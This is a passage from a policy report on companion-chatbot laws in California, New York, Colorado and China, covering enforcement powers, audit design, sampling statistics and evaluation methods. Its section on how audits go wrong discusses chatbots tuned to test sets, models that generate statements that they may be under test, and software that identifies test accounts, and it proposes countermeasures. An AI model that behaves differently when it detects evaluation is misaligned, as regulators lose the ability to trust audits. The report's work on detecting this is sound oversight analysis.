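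The Virginia ruling also complicates the study mode suggested earlier, which would exempt schoolwork from the time limit. An exemption for "educational topics" would face the objection that defeated Virginia's list. It would be safer in court to exempt any mode without characters, memory or notifications, because that exemption depends on how the software works. However, an inspector could then no longer deny a session the exemption because the child was talking about her day.

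Both S9051B and SB 1119 have severability clauses, which are meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. Such a clause would probably save the exit provisions if a court struck down the flattery ban. It helps much less when the defect is in a definition that every duty depends on, as it was in Virginia. A drafter can limit that damage by giving the universal features their own definition of a covered product, with no reference to age and as few subject-matter exemptions as possible.

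## Checking compliance and measuring the effect

Even if a chatbot law survives every court challenge, operators may not build the required features, or the features may not help users. If teenagers in California are just as lonely a year after the time limits begin, the limits may be useless, or operators may have let children start a new session a second after the old one ended. A regulator has to check compliance first so that the legislature knows whether it should repeal the limits or enforce them.

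### Powers to inspect and punish

The table compares four sets of rules, using the text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy, the New York State Senate's print of S9051B, Latham & Watkins' summary of the Chinese Measures, and rules that the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed in August.

| | What the operator must produce | Who sees it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | A risk assessment before each release; an independent audit by January 1, 2029, then every two years | The attorney general gets a summary, and the full report only for cause | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
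| New York, S9051B | No reports or audits | – | $25,000 per violation |
| China, Interim Measures | A safety assessment before launch, after significant changes, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Provincial regulators, who review the reports every year | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| Colorado, proposed rules | A yearly report on crisis referrals, safeguards and age estimation | The attorney general, who can demand supporting records within 30 days | Not set in the rules |

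California's audits examine an operator's policies more than its product. The auditor reports whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes the testing behind its safeguards. The statute guarantees the auditor access to documents but doesn't require the auditor to talk with the chatbot. The operator may restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets. The full report stays confidential, but the operator must post a high-level summary within 90 days.

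The main duties begin on July 1, 2027, and the first audit may come a year and a half later. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that increases the risk to children. But the operator's own risk assessment determines whether the risk has increased, so an operator that underrates a new model's risks avoids the audit. The operator does not have to publish the results of the interface tests it runs on children and parents every two years.

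Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Until then, the main checks on small companion apps will be lawsuits, complaints and any tests the state runs itself. The attorney general must set up a complaint system by January 1, 2028.

New York's attorney general has to find violations without reports from operators. The office must run a complaints website, and it can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. That could cost a company whose main asset is a trained model far more than the fines. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The unit was still hiring, and it will also handle scams, data privacy and the largest AI developers. The article says S9051B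 takes effect in June 2027, but the bill print and ABC News give January 1, so operators would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

China's fines are trivial for a large company, so removal from app stores is probably a stronger threat than a 200,000 yuan fine. App stores there must confirm that a companion app has filed its safety assessment before they list it, and must act against apps that break the rules.

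Colorado's proposal comes closest to requiring tests of the product itself. To judge whether an operator took reasonable measures, the state would consider whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, and whether the safeguards still worked after model updates. One behavior the proposal lists is using loneliness, abandonment or guilt to keep a child talking, which covers several of the manipulative farewells described earlier.

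The proposal also calls for figures that a regulator can interpret. A count of crisis referrals alone is not very informative, because 1,000 referrals of which 80% were justified and 2,000 of which 40% were justified both reached 800 people at risk. Operators would therefore report the share of justified referrals and the total number of conversations. The rules set no standard measure for people at risk who got no referral, although operators must explain how they look for missed cases. The August text also calls for a first report by July 1, 2027, covering calendar year 2027, which will be only half over by then.

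A revised draft of October 6 keeps the start date of January 1, 2027, and the state says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The complaint about certainty is fair. Lenient enforcement also complicates research, because the law may officially take effect months before most operators comply.

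### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a compliance study of a companion chatbot law or announced a penalty under one. States have relied on older laws instead. ABC News reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

In the same month, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's parent company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports their concern that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. A statutory duty would also bind the buyer. Because a state may collect little in fines from an insolvent company, an order to change the product, or conditions on the sale, would do more for users.

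### Testing a rule about conversation

A timer needs very few tests. If a notice is due after 60 minutes of active time, one account on each type of device can chat for 61 minutes and show whether it appears. A chatbot's replies vary, so one polite goodbye is weak evidence about the next. An inspector could test the exit rule drafted earlier, which allows one closing reply that doesn't try to hold the user, like this:

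1. Turn the rule into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the reply raise a new subject?", and settle borderline examples before testing begins.
2. Set up accounts for a 13-year-old, a 16-year-old and an adult on ordinary phones. The statute should authorize this, because an operator's terms of use may forbid false ages and automated messages.
3. Hold conversations of 5, 30 and 90 minutes, and continue some of them over several days.
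4. End each one with a farewell of the kind people really type, such as "mom's calling, gtg." Then leave the account alone for a day and record any messages that arrive.
5. Remove the operator's name, the user's age and the model version from the transcripts. Two people score each reply independently, and a third settles disagreements.
6. Repeat the test after every model update, and on every version that the operator is trying out in an A/B test.

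Test length matters because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Goutbeek describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave them information about self-harm within two minutes, and after 65 minutes it wrote a detailed suicide plan, which a five-minute test would have missed.

### How many farewells to send

If a chatbot breaks the rule in a share *p* of its replies, the chance that *n* replies in a row comply is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An inspector who wants 95% confidence needs enough replies to push that chance below 5%:

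- for a breach rate of 5%, 0.95^59 = 0.048
- for a breach rate of 1%, 0.99^299 = 0.0495

If a product has no breaches in 59 farewells, there is 95% confidence that its breach rate is below 5%. With no breaches in 299, the limit falls to 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of farewells tested. In the 2025 audit of farewells, Flourish had no manipulative replies in 200, so its rate is below about 1.5% with the same confidence, for short conversations like those tested. Chai, with a rate of 13.5%, would get through 59 farewells without a breach only about once in 5,000 attempts.

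Requiring a perfect score can fail operators whose apps are well within the legal limit. If that limit is 1%, an app that breaks the rule once in a thousand replies would fail the 299-farewell test about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few breaches is fairer to these operators without making it easier for an app at the limit to pass.

| Farewells sent | Breaches allowed | Pass rate if true rate is 0.1% | Pass rate if true rate is 0.5% | Pass rate if true rate is 1% |
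|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% | 5% |

Failing such a test doesn't prove a violation. If the true breach rate is exactly 1%, an inspector would expect about three breaches in 299 replies. The inspector needs at least seven breaches to be 95% confident that the rate is above 1%. A result of one to six breaches is inconclusive, and the inspector should run a larger test.

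These figures assume that each farewell is an independent trial. If an inspector sends ten farewells from each of 30 accounts, and replies to the same account have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 replies carry as much information as about 107 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). A perfect score then rules out only rates above 2.8%. Using a new account for each farewell avoids this problem.

A product can also pass overall while failing for one group. Three ages and three conversation lengths make nine combinations, so 299 farewells leave only about 33 for each. Sending 59 in every combination takes 531 farewells and about 370 hours of chat, which software can run in parallel.

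### How audits go wrong

Operators will choose and pay the auditors in California. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. One version bars financial interests between auditor and operator, forbids payment that depends on the result, and makes the lead auditor certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The other omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would supply its own. Even under the stricter version, an auditor who wants to be hired again in two years has a reason to be lenient.

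In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Other auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central pool and subject to repeat checks of their readings. They reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A chatbot law could similarly pay auditors from a fee on operators and let the agency assign them.

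Operators can also tune a chatbot to the test. An agency should publish the scoring rules but keep the test farewells secret and write new ones each year. It can then test the chatbot on both the old and new sets. If the chatbot breaks the rule in 1% of replies to the old set and 6% of replies to the new one, the operator has probably trained it on the old set.

A chatbot may also detect that it is being tested, which would make the audit results too favorable if it then behaved better. During safety evaluations, recent models have sometimes generated statements that they may be in a test. Those evaluations were not audits of companion apps, and the statements alone do not show that the models behaved better.

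The company's own software could do the same by identifying test accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions properly only when software detected a laboratory test, and measurements on the road helped expose this. The equivalent check for a chatbot is a random sample of real farewells, which scorers could read on the operator's servers with names removed. If 3 of 300 test replies break the rule and 24 of 300 real ones do, test accounts are getting a different product from the one users get.

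Goutbeek proposes independent assessments of AI companions modeled on Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars. Public ratings would let buyers compare chatbots on features they can't see before choosing one, such as how it responds when someone tries to leave. SB 1119's confidential reports will do little for buyers, and its public summaries may be too general to help.

### Comparing states as their laws begin

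American chatbot laws will start at different times, unlike Britain's rules on online slots, so researchers can compare states where a law is in force with states where none is. Colorado's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and SB 1119's main duties begin on July 1. Tobey and colleagues list eight more states whose laws start during 2027. Other states have no such law, including Arizona, where the governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

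Researchers could survey teenagers in California and Arizona in spring 2027 and again a year later, and compare the changes:

- effect = (California after − California before) − (Arizona after − Arizona before)

Suppose the share of heavy chatbot users who sleep less than seven hours on school nights falls from 40% to 36% in California and from 41% to 40% in Arizona. The estimated effect is a fall of three percentage points, because California's share would probably have fallen by one point anyway. Colorado would be a poor comparison because its own law would already be changing teenagers' experience there.

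A larger problem is that a company operating nationally may install California's time limits everywhere. Teenagers in Arizona would then get them too, and comparing the two states would show no effect even if the limits work well. Researchers should therefore run the same test accounts in both states to check whether users in each state get the limits.

Loneliness in a state also changes for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Suppose these changes typically move a state's average by 0.05 standard deviations relative to other states. Researchers comparing California with ten other states could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, however many people they surveyed. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, fourteen days without AI assistants reduced loneliness by only 0.10, which this comparison would probably miss.

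Some better comparisons are possible within states or between similar rules:

- **Eighteenth birthdays.** California's locked limits stop applying when a user turns 18. Researchers can compare people just below that age with people just above it, even if the operator uses the same settings nationwide. This says little about 13-year-olds.
- **Reminder intervals.** MultiState reports that Connecticut and Washington require hourly "this is AI" reminders for minors, while Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them every three hours. A comparison could test whether frequent reminders distress lonely users, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.
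- **Random assignment.** A regulator could have an operator show the usage notice after 60 minutes to half of its accounts, chosen at random, and after 120 minutes to the rest.

Random assignment is the clearest way to measure a feature's effect, and operators already have the software for it because they run A/B tests. The objection to experimenting on children is strong for crisis protections, which nobody should withhold, but much weaker for comparing two intervals when nobody knows which is better.

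### Outcomes and sample size

Minutes of use can show that a limit works as designed, but not that it helps users. An evaluation needs to measure outcomes that matter to users, even if the operator's own figures improve.

| Outcome | Source | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sleep diaries or wearable devices | Whether limits end late-night chats |
| Loneliness and time with people | Repeated surveys | Whether users replace chat with company |
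| Distress | A standard questionnaire | Whether a forced break or a colder chatbot harms some users |
| Spending | Payment records | Whether operators make up lost time by selling more |
| Use of other apps | Screen-time records from the phone | Whether users move to another chatbot or to videos |

Deaths prompted several of these laws, but deaths are too rare to use as an outcome measure. If 10 in 100,000 teenagers died by suicide each year and a law prevented one in twenty of those deaths, a study would need to follow about 60 million teenagers in each group for a year to detect the change reliably, which is more teenagers than the United States has.

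Randomized studies can feasibly detect smaller differences in wellbeing. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each group, or 1,570 for an effect of 0.10. If researchers also survey everyone beforehand, and the before and after scores have a correlation of 0.6, they need only about 1,000 per group. But nearly two thirds of the Character.AI users in the survey by Zhang and colleagues dropped out within a year. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 2,700 people per group to have 1,000 at the end.

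The study also has to recruit people who are likely to reach the time limit. If only one teenager in ten reaches it, an effect of 0.10 on those teenagers averages 0.01 across all participants, and the study needs 157,000 people in each group. Researchers should enroll heavy users before the law takes effect, which for SB 1119 means by June 2027.

### Data that only companies have

Researchers need to know when each participant used the chatbot, which settings applied, when they changed and how much the person spent. They rarely need the text of the conversations. Participants can consent to sharing their usage, settings and spending records, with a parent's consent for children.

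SB 1119 doesn't require operators to supply such data and may discourage it. The bill bars them from using or sharing a child's personal information except for purposes such as providing the service, protecting users' safety or complying with the law. An operator could argue that research protects safety, but a cautious legal department would probably refuse to share the data. A legislature can solve this by requiring operators to disclose it.

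Other jurisdictions already have part of what is needed. Chinese safety assessments must cover how many people use a service, for how long and at what ages. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the state's act lets the attorney general add metrics to the yearly report if they are needed to judge whether safeguards work. The office could therefore try to add session lengths. Europe may need a separate exemption for research. Goutbeek warns that a chatbot studied for these harms in a clinical setting there would be classified as a medical device, which blocks the studies that regulators need.

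### What result should change the law

A legislature should decide how it will respond before it sees the results, because afterward each side can find a figure that suits it.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Many operators fail the audit | Enforce the rule before judging its effect |
| Operators comply and users benefit | Keep the rule, and tighten it only if stricter versions did better |
| Users spend less time on covered apps but just as much on substitutes | Count time across operators, or drop the limit |
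| The results rule out a worthwhile benefit | Repeal features that restrict users or cost a lot |
| Distress rises, or fewer people at risk reach help | Suspend the feature and investigate |
| The results are too imprecise to tell | Extend the study |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself rule out a benefit. Suppose a legislature considers a reduction in loneliness of at least 0.05 standard deviations worthwhile. An estimated reduction of 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.04 rules out a reduction that large and supports repeal. The same estimate with an interval from −0.08 to 0.12 doesn't, because the study was too small.

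Exit controls need a different standard. They burden users so little that they are worth keeping if they let people leave, even if surveys show no change in loneliness.

A review date makes it harder for a legislature to ignore the results. It also creates a deadline for collecting data before the law starts, which researchers can't do afterward. Companies can reasonably object that they need stable rules, and consumer groups that every review invites lobbying. Automatic expiry makes the lobbying problem worse, since opponents only have to block a vote. It is best reserved for the most restrictive features, where the state should have to show that the restriction works. For a law that starts in July 2027, a review at the end of 2030 would have three years of outcomes and the first round of audits to draw on. The clause could read:

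1. Every three months, an operator shall report to the agency the distribution of session lengths and daily use by age group, and the date of every change to a required feature.
2. With the consent of a participant, and of a parent if the participant is a child, an operator shall give approved researchers that person's times of use, settings and spending. It shall not give them the text of conversations.
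3. The agency may direct an operator to vary the timing of usage notices among randomly chosen accounts. It shall not withhold any crisis protection.
4. By December 31, 2030, the agency shall publish an independent evaluation of each required feature and recommend whether to keep, change or repeal it.
5. Time limits that a user cannot change expire on December 31, 2032, unless the legislature renews them. All other provisions remain in force.
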